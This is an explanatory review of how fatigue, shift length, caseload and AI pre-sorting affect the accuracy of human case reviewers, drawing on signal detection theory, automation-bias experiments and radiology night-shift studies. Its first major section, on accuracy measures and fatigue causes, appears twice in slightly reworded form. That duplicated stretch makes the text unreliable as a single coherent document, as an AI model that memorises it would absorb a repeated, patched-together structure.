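# Human Reviewer Accuracy over Long Shifts and with AI Pre-Sorting

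## What reviewers do, how accuracy is measured, and what can change it

Case review means judging files one after another against a fixed standard. Radiologists do this with scans, insurance adjusters with claims, benefits officers with applications and court staff with debt filings. Most files are usually in order, so the reviewer's main job is to find the few that are not. Tiredness can change how well reviewers do this, and many of them work long shifts or nights. AI pre-sorting, which means any step in which software ranks, filters, flags, summarises or recommends before a person judges the case, can also change how well they do it. Organisations adopt it hoping that reviewers will work faster and feel surer of their decisions without repeating the software's mistakes.

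### Hits, false alarms and the willingness to flag

Suppose an insurance clerk checks 1,000 claim files for a rare defect, such as a treatment date before the policy began, and flags or passes each one. Fifty of the files are defective. Her sensitivity, which lawyers who review documents call recall, is the share of those 50 that she flags. Her specificity is the share of the 950 sound files that she passes, and her false-alarm rate is the share of them that she flags. Her precision is the share of all the files she flags that are defective.

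Suppose that in the morning she catches 80% of the defects and wrongly flags 10% of the files without defects. She finds 40 defects, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms. Her precision is 40 out of 135, or about 30%, which is low but ordinary when defects are rare. Late in the afternoon, on another 1,000 files just like these, she catches 70% of the defects and wrongly flags 6% of the files without defects. She misses 15 defects but raises only 57 false alarms.

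Whether she got worse depends on the measure, since her sensitivity fell but her specificity and precision both rose. The share of all files she judged correctly also rose, from 89.5% to 92.8%, but that figure is close to useless here because a clerk who passed every file unread would score 95%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way out. Each file gives the clerk some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Defective files give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and she flags a file when the evidence passes some threshold. The distance between the two groups is d-prime (d′), a measure of how well she can tell them apart. The threshold is her criterion (c), the amount of evidence she wants before she flags. Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid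 Ultrasound*, use the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is also called sensitivity. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. In the morning the clerk's d′ is therefore 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and her criterion is −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. In the afternoon her d′ is 2.08 and her criterion has risen to 0.52. She can still tell good files from bad ones about as well as before, but she needs more evidence before she flags one.

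For comparison, the last row of the table shows a hypothetical afternoon when she misses the same 15 defects because her skill really has dropped.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Defects missed | Sound files flagged | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 | 30% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Afternoon, stricter | 70% | 6% | 15 | 57 | 38% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Afternoon, less able | 70% | 16% | 15 | 152 | 19% | 1.5 | 0.2 |

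A manager who looked only at missed defects could not tell the two afternoons apart, and the remedies differ. Asking a strict clerk to flag more freely will recover some defects at the price of more false alarms. Asking the same of a clerk who can no longer see the difference mostly produces false alarms. (Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which causes endless confusion; here sensitivity always means the hit rate.)

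Real reviewers differ in both d′ and criterion. Pillong and colleagues had six examiners classify ultrasound images of 149 salivary-gland growths as benign or malignant, and scored them against laboratory findings on the tissue. Their d′ ranged from 0.83 to 2.52, and the two examiners with the lowest d′ were also the most inclined to call a growth malignant. Because the study had only six examiners and wide margins of error on the criterion, it is little more than an illustration.

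A change in criterion can also look like an improvement. In one experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers added fake targets to a simulated breast-screening task to keep observers alert. They found more of the targets, but their false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not rise.

The formulas break down when false alarms are very rare. A drop in d′ should push hits down and false alarms up, while a stricter criterion pushes both down. But if the clerk starts with almost no false alarms, their rate can't fall much further, and the two explanations become indistinguishable, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate*. Suppose she raises no false alarms on the 950 sound files. The usual fix replaces the zero with a rate of about 0.05%. If her hit rate then falls from 80% to 70%, her calculated d′ falls from 4.1 to 3.8, even if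 only her caution changed.

### Rare defects and the answer key

Rare targets can shift a reviewer's criterion even without fatigue. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers became much stricter when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and their d′ did not change significantly. The shift is probably smaller in an office, because few claims clerks get the immediate feedback after each item that made it larger, and because small studies tended to report the biggest effects. The finding still matters for any software that changes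 how many defective files a reviewer sees.

Rarity also makes accuracy harder to measure. To calculate a hit rate, somebody has to know which files are defective, and in ordinary work nobody does. Researchers can build a test set with known answers, but they usually fill it with defective cases to save time, which removes the rarity that makes the real job hard. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to the everyday workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in the sitting, where half the cases were cancers.

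Most studies of working reviewers have no planted cases, so they use discrepancies instead, meaning differences between a first reading and a later check. A discrepancy can stand in for an error as long as the checker is better placed than the first reader to judge the case. It is an unreliable measure if the checker is also tired, or has read the first opinion and is inclined to agree with it.

### What "fatigue" runs together

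A radiologist at the end of a night shift has been reading scans for hours, has been awake even longer, is working when her body is ready for sleep, and may have had twice the usual number of scans. People call the result fatigue, but these are four separate causes that predict different patterns of error.

Time on task is how long, or over how many cases, a reviewer has worked since her last break. If it is what matters, errors should build up within a session and fall back after a rest, whatever the time of day. The classic finding, from experiments on radar and clock watching in the 1940s, is the vigilance decrement: people detect fewer rare targets as the session wears on. Its cause is still disputed. Klein and Feltmate's review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), reports that the criterion usually tightens with time, but that results for d′ differ between studies. A 1995 analysis of 138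 experimental conditions found that d′ fell in the great majority of them. Later critics replied that the floor effect worked through above could explain many of those falls. Klein and Feltmate accept that this artefact exists but think it goes too far to dismiss every loss of skill because of it. They also suggest that the observer may have stopped looking for a while. She then flags nothing, good or bad, and the figures can look like a stricter criterion combined with a lower d′.

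It is uncertain how much of this applies to reviewing files. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view, and a claim form, unlike a blip on a screen, stays in view until the clerk finishes with it.

Time awake and sleep debt should affect accuracy differently from a long stretch of work. A clerk who has slept five hours a night all week should be less accurate from her first file on Friday morning, and a coffee break should not fix that. Sleep debt and long stretches of work can also compound each other. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* reports that demanding work over a long stretch, combined with sleep debt built up over the week, caused extra lapses of sustained attention but largely did not affect the ability to hold back a wrong response.

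The time of night can also affect accuracy. Circadian misalignment means working when the body clock favours sleep, however short the shift. Alertness is lowest at roughly three to five in the morning, so a reviewer who slept well and started at two is still likely to struggle at four.

Finally, caseload is the number of files that arrive in the time available. When too many arrive, a reviewer gives each one less attention, so errors should increase during busy hours, whenever in the shift they occur. Too little work may also be harmful. *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day*, a study of simulated driving, notes that an undemanding task can cause boredom and lapses of attention.

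In a normal workplace these causes change together, which makes many shift studies hard to interpret. Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance*, separated several of them by housing 17 young adults for about three weeks without clocks or daylight, on "days" of 42.85 hours. The human body clock has a cycle of about 24.2 hours and cannot adjust to days that long, so each waking period began at a different point in the cycle. A participant could have just woken at biological midnight, or have been awake for 25 hours at biological noon. Eight participants had enough time in bed overall, while the other nine had the equivalent of 5.6 hours in every 24.

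In a simple test of pressing a button when a signal appears, the well-rested group took an average of 306 milliseconds at the best combination of body clock and time awake and 571 at the worst. The group short of sleep averaged 297 and 2,614. Even people with a heavy sleep debt could respond normally at some times and very slowly at others. But pressing a button is very different from deciding whether a claim is valid, and *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reports that very little research links scores on fatigue tests to the errors radiologists make.

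Field data are consistent with this. *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness* (Vieten, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2026) combined 48 studies in which workers rated their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale. Ratings were 0.66 standard deviations higher on night shifts than on day shifts. They rose through the night until about the seventh hour, when they were 1.5 standard deviations higher than in the first hour, but showed no consistent trend over day shifts. If hours on duty were enough to make people sleepy, ratings should have risen over day shifts too. Vieten and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of hours on duty from the effects of the body clock and time awake, and that sleepiness is only one part of fatigue.

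### What the software does before the reviewer starts

Each form of pre-sorting exposes the reviewer to a different kind of mistake. Ranking, the mildest form, puts the most suspicious files first but still shows her all of them. She knows the software rated the files at the bottom least suspicious, so by the end of a long day she is likely to give a defective file there only a quick look.

Filtering out is more drastic, because nobody looks at the discarded files. Suppose the software removes 600 of the clerk's 1,000 files as sound, and five of the 50 defective files go with them. If she catches 80% of the 45 that are left, she finds 36, so the sensitivity of the whole process drops to 72% even though hers is still 80%. To match the 40 defects she found unaided, she would have to catch 89% of those she sees. She might get part of the way there, because defects now make up 11% of her pile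 instead of 5%, and Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expect reviewers to catch more when targets are more common. They also expect a pile without its easy cases to be more tiring. Only a trial can show which effect is larger, and it has to count the defects in the discarded files.

Flagging software marks a suspicious file, or a spot in it, and the clerk may then skim anything unmarked. The marks can also be wrong. Based on experience with older computer-aided detection in breast screening, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton warn that false prompts may interrupt the reader and lower specificity.

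A summary saves the most reading, and I think it is the hardest form to check.

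## What reviewers do, how accuracy is measured, and what can change it

Case review means judging files one after another against a fixed standard. Radiologists do it with scans, insurance adjusters with claims, benefits officers with applications and court staff with debt filings. Most files are usually in order, so the reviewer's main job is to find the few that are not. Tiredness can change how well reviewers do this, and many of them work long shifts or nights. AI pre-sorting, which means any step in which software ranks, filters, flags, summarises or recommends before a person judges the case, can also change it. Organisations adopt pre-sorting in the hope that reviewers will work faster and feel surer of their decisions without repeating the software's mistakes.

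### Hits, false alarms and the willingness to flag

For example, an insurance clerk might check 1,000 claim files for a rare defect, such as a treatment date before the policy began. Fifty of the files are defective, and she either flags or passes each file. Her sensitivity, which lawyers who review documents call recall, is the share of the 50 defective files that she flags. Her specificity is the share of the 950 sound files that she passes, and her false-alarm rate is the share of them that she wrongly flags. Her precision is the share of the files she flags that are defective.

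Suppose that in the morning she catches 80% of the defects and wrongly flags 10% of the files without defects. She finds 40 defects, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms. Her precision is 40 out of 135, or 30%, a low figure but quite ordinary when defects are rare. Late in the afternoon, on another 1,000 files just like these, she catches 70% of the defects and wrongly flags 6% of the other files, so she misses 15 defects and raises only 57 false alarms.

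Whether she got worse depends on the measure. Her sensitivity fell, but her specificity and precision rose. The share of all files she judged correctly also rose, from 89.5% to 92.8%, but this measure is close to useless here because a clerk who passed every file unread would score 95%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, gives a better answer. Each file presents the clerk with some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Defective files present more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and she flags a file when the evidence passes some threshold. The distance between the two groups is d-prime (d′), a measure of how well she can tell them apart. The threshold is her criterion (c), the amount of evidence she wants before she flags. Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in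 Parotid Ultrasound*, use the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is also called sensitivity. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. In the morning the clerk's d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and her criterion is −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. In the afternoon her d′ is 2.08 and her criterion has risen to 0.52, which means she can still tell good files from bad ones about as well as before but needs more evidence before she flags a file.

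For comparison, the last row of the table shows an afternoon when she misses the same 15 defects because her skill really has dropped.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Defects missed | Sound files flagged | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 | 30% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Afternoon, stricter | 70% | 6% | 15 | 57 | 38% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Afternoon, less able | 70% | 16% | 15 | 152 | 19% | 1.5 | 0.2 |

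A manager who looked only at missed defects could not tell the two afternoons apart, and the remedies differ. Asking a strict clerk to flag more freely will recover some defects at the price of more false alarms. Asking the same of a clerk who can no longer see the difference is a much worse bargain. (Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity" as well, which causes endless confusion with the hit rate.)

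Real reviewers differ in both d′ and criterion. Pillong and colleagues had six examiners classify ultrasound images of 149 salivary-gland growths as benign or malignant, then checked their answers against laboratory findings on the tissue. The examiners' d′ ranged from 0.83 to 2.52, and the two with the lowest d′ were also the readiest to call a growth malignant. The study had only six examiners and wide margins of error on the criterion, so it is little more than an illustration.

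A change in criterion can also look like an improvement. In one experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers added fake targets to a simulated screening task to make targets seem less rare. Observers found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not rise.

The formulas become unreliable when false alarms are very rare. A drop in d′ should lower hits and raise false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both. But if the clerk starts with almost no false alarms, they can't fall much further, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that nobody can then tell the two explanations apart. Suppose she raises no false alarms on the 950 sound files. The usual fix replaces the zero with a rate of about 0.05%. If her hit rate then falls from 80% to 70%, her calculated d′ drops from 4.1 to 3.8, even if she only became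 more cautious.

### Rare defects and the answer key

Rare targets are enough to shift a reviewer's criterion, even without fatigue. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers became much stricter when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their d′ did not change significantly. The shift in an office is probably smaller, because immediate feedback after each item made it larger and few claims clerks get any, and because small studies tended to report the biggest effects. The finding still matters for any software that changes how many defective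 files a reviewer sees.

Rarity also makes accuracy harder to measure. To calculate a hit rate, researchers need to know which files are defective, and in ordinary work nobody knows. They can build a test set with known answers, but they usually pack it with defective cases to save time, which removes the rarity that makes the real job hard. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to the everyday workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in that sitting, where cancers made up half the cases.

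Most studies of working reviewers have no planted cases, so they use discrepancies, meaning differences between a first reading and a later check. A discrepancy is a reasonable proxy for an error if the checker is better placed than the first reader to judge the case. It becomes unreliable if the checker is also tired, or has read the first opinion and is inclined to agree with it.

### What "fatigue" runs together

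A radiologist's fatigue at the end of a night shift can have four separate causes: hours of reading scans, an even longer time awake, working when the body is primed for sleep, and sometimes twice the usual number of scans. Each would be expected to produce a different pattern of errors.

Time on task is how long, or over how many cases, a reviewer has worked since her last break. If it is what matters, errors should build up within a session and fall after a rest, whatever the time of day. Early experiments on radar and clock watching found that people detect fewer rare targets as a session goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Psychologists still dispute its cause. In their review, *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that the criterion usually tightens with time, but that studies disagree about d′. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found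 that d′ fell in the great majority of them. Later critics replied that many of these falls could be an artefact of false alarms too rare to fall any further. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact exists but think it doesn't justify dismissing every loss of skill. They also raise the possibility that observers stop looking for a while. An observer who does this flags nothing, whether or not it is a target, and the results can look like a stricter criterion combined with a lower d′.

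It is uncertain how far these findings apply to file review. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. Unlike a blip on a screen, a claim form stays on the desk until the clerk finishes it.

Time awake and sleep debt should affect accuracy differently from time on task. A clerk who has slept five hours a night all week should be less accurate from her first file on Friday morning, and a coffee break should not fix that. Sleep debt and time on task can also compound each other. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* reports that long, demanding work combined with sleep debt built up over the week caused extra lapses in sustained attention but left the ability to hold back a wrong response largely intact.

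Another factor is circadian misalignment, which means working when the body clock favours sleep, however short the shift. Alertness is lowest from roughly three to five in the morning, so a reviewer who slept well and started at two should still struggle at four.

Caseload is the number of files that arrive in the time available. When too many arrive, the reviewer gives each one less attention, so errors should be more frequent in busy hours, whenever in the shift those occur. Too little work may also do harm. *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day*, a study of simulated driving, notes that an undemanding task can cause boredom and lapses of attention.

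In a normal workplace these causes change together, so many shift studies are hard to interpret. In *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance*, Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016) separated several of them by housing 17 young adults for about three weeks in rooms with no clue to the time, on "days" of 42.85 hours. The human body clock runs at about 24.2 hours and cannot adjust to a day that long, so successive waking periods began at different points in its cycle. A participant could have just woken at biological midnight, or have been awake for 25 hours at biological noon. Eight participants had enough time in bed overall, and the other nine had the equivalent of 5.6 hours in every 24.

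On a simple test of responding to a signal as fast as possible, the well-rested group averaged 306 milliseconds at the best combination of body clock and time awake and 571 at the worst. The group short of sleep averaged 297 and 2,614. So even people with a heavy sleep debt could respond normally at the right hour and very slowly at the wrong one. A reaction-time test is very different from deciding whether a claim is valid, though, and Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, complain that very little research links scores on fatigue measures to the errors radiologists make.

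Workplace data show a similar pattern. *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness* (Vieten, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2026) combined 48 studies in which people rated their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale. Ratings were 0.66 standard deviations higher on night shifts than on day shifts. They rose during night shifts until about the seventh hour, when they were 1.5 standard deviations higher than in the first hour, but showed no consistent trend over day shifts. If hours on duty alone made people sleepy, ratings should have risen over day shifts too. Vieten and colleagues caution that they cannot cleanly separate the effects of hours on duty from those of the body clock and time awake, and that sleepiness is only one part of fatigue.

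### What the software does before the reviewer starts

Each form of pre-sorting exposes the reviewer to a different kind of mistake. Ranking is the mildest form. The software puts the most suspicious files first, and the reviewer still sees all of them. But she knows that files near the bottom were rated less suspicious, so after a full day of reviewing she is likely to give a defective file there only a quick look.

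Filtering out is more drastic, because nobody looks at the discarded files. Suppose the software removes 600 of the clerk's 1,000 files as sound, including five of the 50 defective ones. If she catches 80% of the 45 that are left, she finds 36. Her own sensitivity is still 80%, but the sensitivity of the whole process has dropped to 72%. To match the 40 defects she found unaided, she would have to catch 89% of those she sees. She might get closer to that rate, because defects now make up 11% of her pile instead of 5%, and Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expect reviewers to catch more when targets are more common. But they also suggest that a pile without its easy cases may be more tiring. Only a trial can show which effect is larger, and it has to count the defects in the discarded files.

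Flagging software marks a suspicious file, or a spot in it, and the clerk may then skim whatever is unmarked. The marks can also be wrong. Based on experience with older computer-aided detection in breast screening, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton warn that false prompts may interrupt the reader and lower specificity.

A summary saves a lot of reading but is probably the hardest form to check. If it leaves out the date that matters, the clerk will notice only by opening the full file, which the summary was meant to save her from reading.

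Recommending goes furthest, since the software proposes the verdict itself and agreeing is easiest. Adding an explanation does not reliably help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summing up earlier experiments, notes that explanations can make people rely on the software too much, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone.

### Automation bias, and how to catch it

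Automation bias is following software when it is wrong. A reviewer makes an omission error when she misses a defect that the software did not flag, and a commission error when she accepts its wrong advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people rely on a system to save time or effort as well as because they trust it, so a clerk who thinks poorly of the software may still accept its verdicts on a busy day.

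The rate at which reviewers agree with the software is a poor measure of automation bias, and so is their overall accuracy. Suppose the software recommends a verdict on 1,000 files and is wrong on 50. A reviewer who accepts every verdict is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who catches 30 of the 50 errors and never overrules a correct verdict is right 98% of the time. The two differ far more on the 50 files the software got wrong, where they score 0% and 60%, so a test of automation bias has to measure accuracy on those files.

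The tester also has to know what reviewers would have decided without the software. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the possible outcomes when a person judges a case, sees the software's advice and judges again. Abandoning a right answer to follow wrong advice is over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer when the advice is right is under-reliance. If the person and the software agreed from the start, the final answer doesn't show how much the person relies on the software.

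Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) applied this logic in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells from images alone, then did it again two weeks later with AI predictions, and the researchers counted the correct estimates that wrong advice had overturned. The two-week gap matters because asking people to commit to an answer just before they see the advice is a known way to reduce over-reliance, as *Trusting the Tool* notes. A test that does this may understate over-reliance in offices where the advice comes first.

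Errors of omission are harder to detect, and some experiments cannot detect them. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), respondents always saw the AI's input before they could correct anything, so the experiment could detect only errors of commission. A test for omission needs defective files that the software did not flag. If there are ten such files, and clerks working unaided catch eight while clerks using the software catch five, the software accounts for three of the five misses, because the other two would have happened without it.

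Reviewers' own reports cannot replace such tests. In the experiment by Bermudez and colleagues, how alert people felt only weakly predicted how they performed. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people given fluent AI assistance had a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more.

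So confidence has to be compared with accuracy, file by file. Reviewers who say they are 90% sure should be right about nine times in ten. If software raises their average confidence from 75% to 85%, the increase is justified if their accuracy rises by the same amount, but if accuracy stays at 75%, they have become overconfident. Confidence should also be examined separately on the files the software got wrong. A reviewer who is really checking will often find that her own reading conflicts with the software's advice, and her confidence on those files should drop.

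## Night shifts and long shifts in hospital radiology

Radiology has some of the fullest records of how accuracy changes with the hour, because many hospitals have every night scan read twice. The radiologist on duty, often a resident (a doctor still training in the specialty), writes a preliminary report that the emergency doctors act on. In the morning, a senior radiologist (an attending in the United States, a consultant in Britain) reads the same scan and issues the final report. A difference between the two reports is called a discrepancy.

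### The morning check

Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, followed this process at Nottingham University Hospitals for three weeks. Eleven residents reported on 993 overnight CT and MRI scans, and 48 consultants reviewed their reports. The consultants disagreed with 144 of them (14.5%). Most disagreements were minor, but 38 could have influenced immediate treatment and another 18 were major, meaning the resident had got a critical finding wrong. In 45 of these 56 cases, the resident had not mentioned the finding at all. Two years later, the team checked the patients' notes and found no documented harm, perhaps because the morning review had come in time.

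The discrepancy rate in Nottingham was 14.5%, 5.6% or 1.8%, depending on how serious a disagreement must be to count. Published rates range from about 0.14% to 30%, and most of that spread must come from differences in how studies define and check for discrepancies.

The final report is also an opinion, and a senior who has read the first report may repeat its mistakes. Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024) call this "satisfaction of report" in *Errors in Radiology*. The discrepancy rate leaves out findings that both readers miss. It is also a poor measure of sensitivity, because it divides by all scans, including those with nothing to find. In Nottingham, 15 of the 18 major discrepancies were missed findings, equal to 1.5% of scans. If one scan in ten contained a critical finding, the residents would have missed about 15% of those findings.

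A discrepancy rate is more useful for comparing one hour with another, provided that the check is equally strict for both.

### Day against night

*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues, 2020) covers 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis that 32 fellows at one American hospital read outside normal hours between 2014 and 2018. The study counted any discrepancy that affected the patient's care as an error. The fellows made errors on 44 of 2,195 daytime scans (2.0%) and 240 of 7,895 night scans (3.0%). Their error rate at night was 2.5% in the first half of the shift and 3.7% in the second.

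This study's result applies to fellows, fully trained doctors early in their careers who have finished residency and are training further in a subspecialty. Attending radiologists did the checking. Some accounts incorrectly describe the fellows as senior staff. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off-Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020), for example, relays an accompanying editorial's message that even attending-level radiologists make more errors at night.

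Caseload does not explain the higher error rate at night, because the work was lighter then. The fellows also had at least 11 hours off before each shift and worked no more than five such shifts in a row. Patient Safety Solutions adds the error rates for the two halves of the day shift, 1.1% before noon and 2.6% after. Together with the night figures, these rates give a rough test of three causes that "fatigue" lumps together: hours into the shift, the body clock and hours awake. If only hours into the shift mattered, the error rate should have been the same at the start of the night and day shifts, but it was more than twice as high at the start of the night. The body clock should not have made afternoons so much worse than mornings, beyond perhaps a dip after lunch. Hours awake is the best fit, since a fellow who gets up at seven and starts work at eight in the evening has already been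 awake for 13 hours. This is a guess, though, because the rates imply only about ten errors before noon, and the difference between the two halves of the day shift was not statistically significant.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The daytime scans came from weekends and holidays, while the night scans came from the whole week, so the patients may have differed. Patient Safety Solutions suggests that fellows may have rushed to clear their work before handing over, which would raise errors at the end of a shift even if they were still alert.

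The difference between day and night also depends on the kind of scan. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, analysed 5.9 million scans from an American teleradiology company, whose radiologists read scans for distant hospitals. For common examinations such as X-rays and ordinary CT, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. For advanced examinations such as MRI and CT of the blood vessels, it was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. The paper also reports a relative risk of 0.57 for day compared with night on common scans, which doesn't match the crude rates, though statistical adjustment may explain the mismatch. The crude rates suggest that night work made little difference to routine scans.

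### Hours into the shift

The largest study of shift length, by Tarek Hanna, Christine Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), covered 2,922,377 examinations that a teleradiology company handled in 2015. Radiologists at the client hospitals, who did most of the second readings, and the company's own quality checks found 4,294 major discrepancies, a rate of 0.15%. The study's best-known result is that errors came on average about nine hours into the shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours.

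The nine-hour figure is doubtful. The study's abstract gives 8.97 hours (standard deviation 2.28) as the time into the shift at which errors occurred, but Health Imaging's report on the study gives the same numbers for the average length of shifts with an error, compared with 7.98 hours for shifts without one. Health Imaging's version is more plausible, because errors spread evenly over a nine-hour shift would occur four and a half hours in on average. For the average to reach nine hours, nearly all of them would have to occur at the very end of the shift.

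The late peak is in the number of errors, and the abstract does not give the number of scans the radiologists read in each hour. Since many shifts end before the tenth hour, the error rate per scan at that point could be worse than the count suggests. It could also be no worse than earlier in the shift, if the company's busiest hours fell late in its longest shifts.

The findings on volume have a similar problem. Shifts with a major discrepancy contained 119 scans on average, and all shifts together averaged 68. It looks as if busy radiologists make more mistakes per scan, but a shift with 200 scans offers ten times as many chances of an error as a shift with 20. If every scan carried exactly the same risk, the average volume of shifts with an error would be roughly the mean plus the variance divided by the mean:

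67.6 + 60.24² ÷ 67.6 ≈ 121

The observed figure was 119, so chance alone would produce the difference even if workload had no effect on accuracy. The same objection applies to the one-hour difference in shift length, because longer shifts contain more scans. Shifts with errors were also faster-paced, at about 13 scans an hour compared with 11, but that comparison is open to the same bias.

A much smaller study, *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents* (Ruutiainen and colleagues, 2013), deals with this better. It examined 8,062 reports that residents wrote on 12-hour overnight shifts, in which faculty radiologists found 79 major discrepancies. Residents read fewer scans at the end of the shift, so the last two hours held only 15% of the reports without a major discrepancy, but they accounted for 29% of the major discrepancies. The rates in the last column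 below are calculated from the published shares, which add up to slightly less than 100%.

| Hours into shift | Share of major discrepancies | Share of other reports | Major discrepancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 5% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 2 to 4 | 15% | 15% | 1.0% |
| 4 to 6 | 16% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 6 to 8 | 15% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 8 to 10 | 15% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 10 to 12 | 29% | 15% | 1.9% |

The rate of major discrepancies was flat for ten hours and then more than doubled. After adjustment for the type of scan, the patient's location and the number of scans in the shift, the odds of a major discrepancy were still 1.94 times as high in the last two hours (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.21). Steadily growing tiredness should raise the rate gradually, so the approaching handover may partly explain the sudden jump. Ruutiainen and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of fatigue from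 those of a disrupted body clock. The type of scan mattered more than the hour, with the odds of a major discrepancy more than five times as high for CT and ultrasound as for plain X-rays.

Two 2011 conference abstracts by the same researchers cover tests of schedule changes. *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate* (Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon, 2011) reports that cutting night shifts from 12 hours to 10 lowered the rate of major discrepancies on CT from 2.2% to 1.1%. This is the most direct evidence for limiting hours, but the study compares one period with another and has no control group. Dropping the last two hours from the table above would reduce the overall rate only from about 1.0% to 0.8%, so a fall by half suggests that either residents did better throughout the night when they had a shorter shift ahead or something else had changed. The rate still peaked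 modestly, at 1.7%, in the final two hours of the shorter shift, which is consistent with a handover effect.

In the other abstract, Ruutiainen, Scanlon and Itri studied residents who worked a single Saturday night to keep the schedule within duty-hour limits. These residents had significantly more major discrepancies than residents working the first Saturday of a one- or two-week run of nights. Both groups were on their first night, so habituation can't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that residents facing a full week of nights prepared for it differently.

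Other work on residents suggests a similar pattern but measures accuracy less directly. RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting* describes an analysis in which residents' drafts became less similar to the final reports over the working day and week. According to Aquino, Shah and Kaplan (2025), in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, residents' reports improved again after breaks, as would be expected if time on task is part of the cause.

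### Scans per shift

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoided the problem with the teleradiology figures by dividing the errors at each shift volume by all the scans read in shifts of that volume. Their data came from attending neuroradiologists at one American academic centre between 2014 and 2020, almost all on day and evening shifts. The radiologists made 1.59 errors per 1,000 scans in shifts of up to 26 scans and 2.58 in busier ones. The rate was 1.34 in shifts of 19 or fewer scans and 3.03 in shifts of 67 to 90.

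The paper overstates some of these findings. It calls the highest rate "226% higher" than the lowest, when it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher. It also says that limiting shifts to 19 scans could cut errors by 57%. A drop from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 would be a 43% cut, and the limit would achieve that only if low volume causes the low rate. The cutoff of 26 scans is the one that best separated the groups in these data, and a cutoff chosen that way usually separates groups less well in new data.

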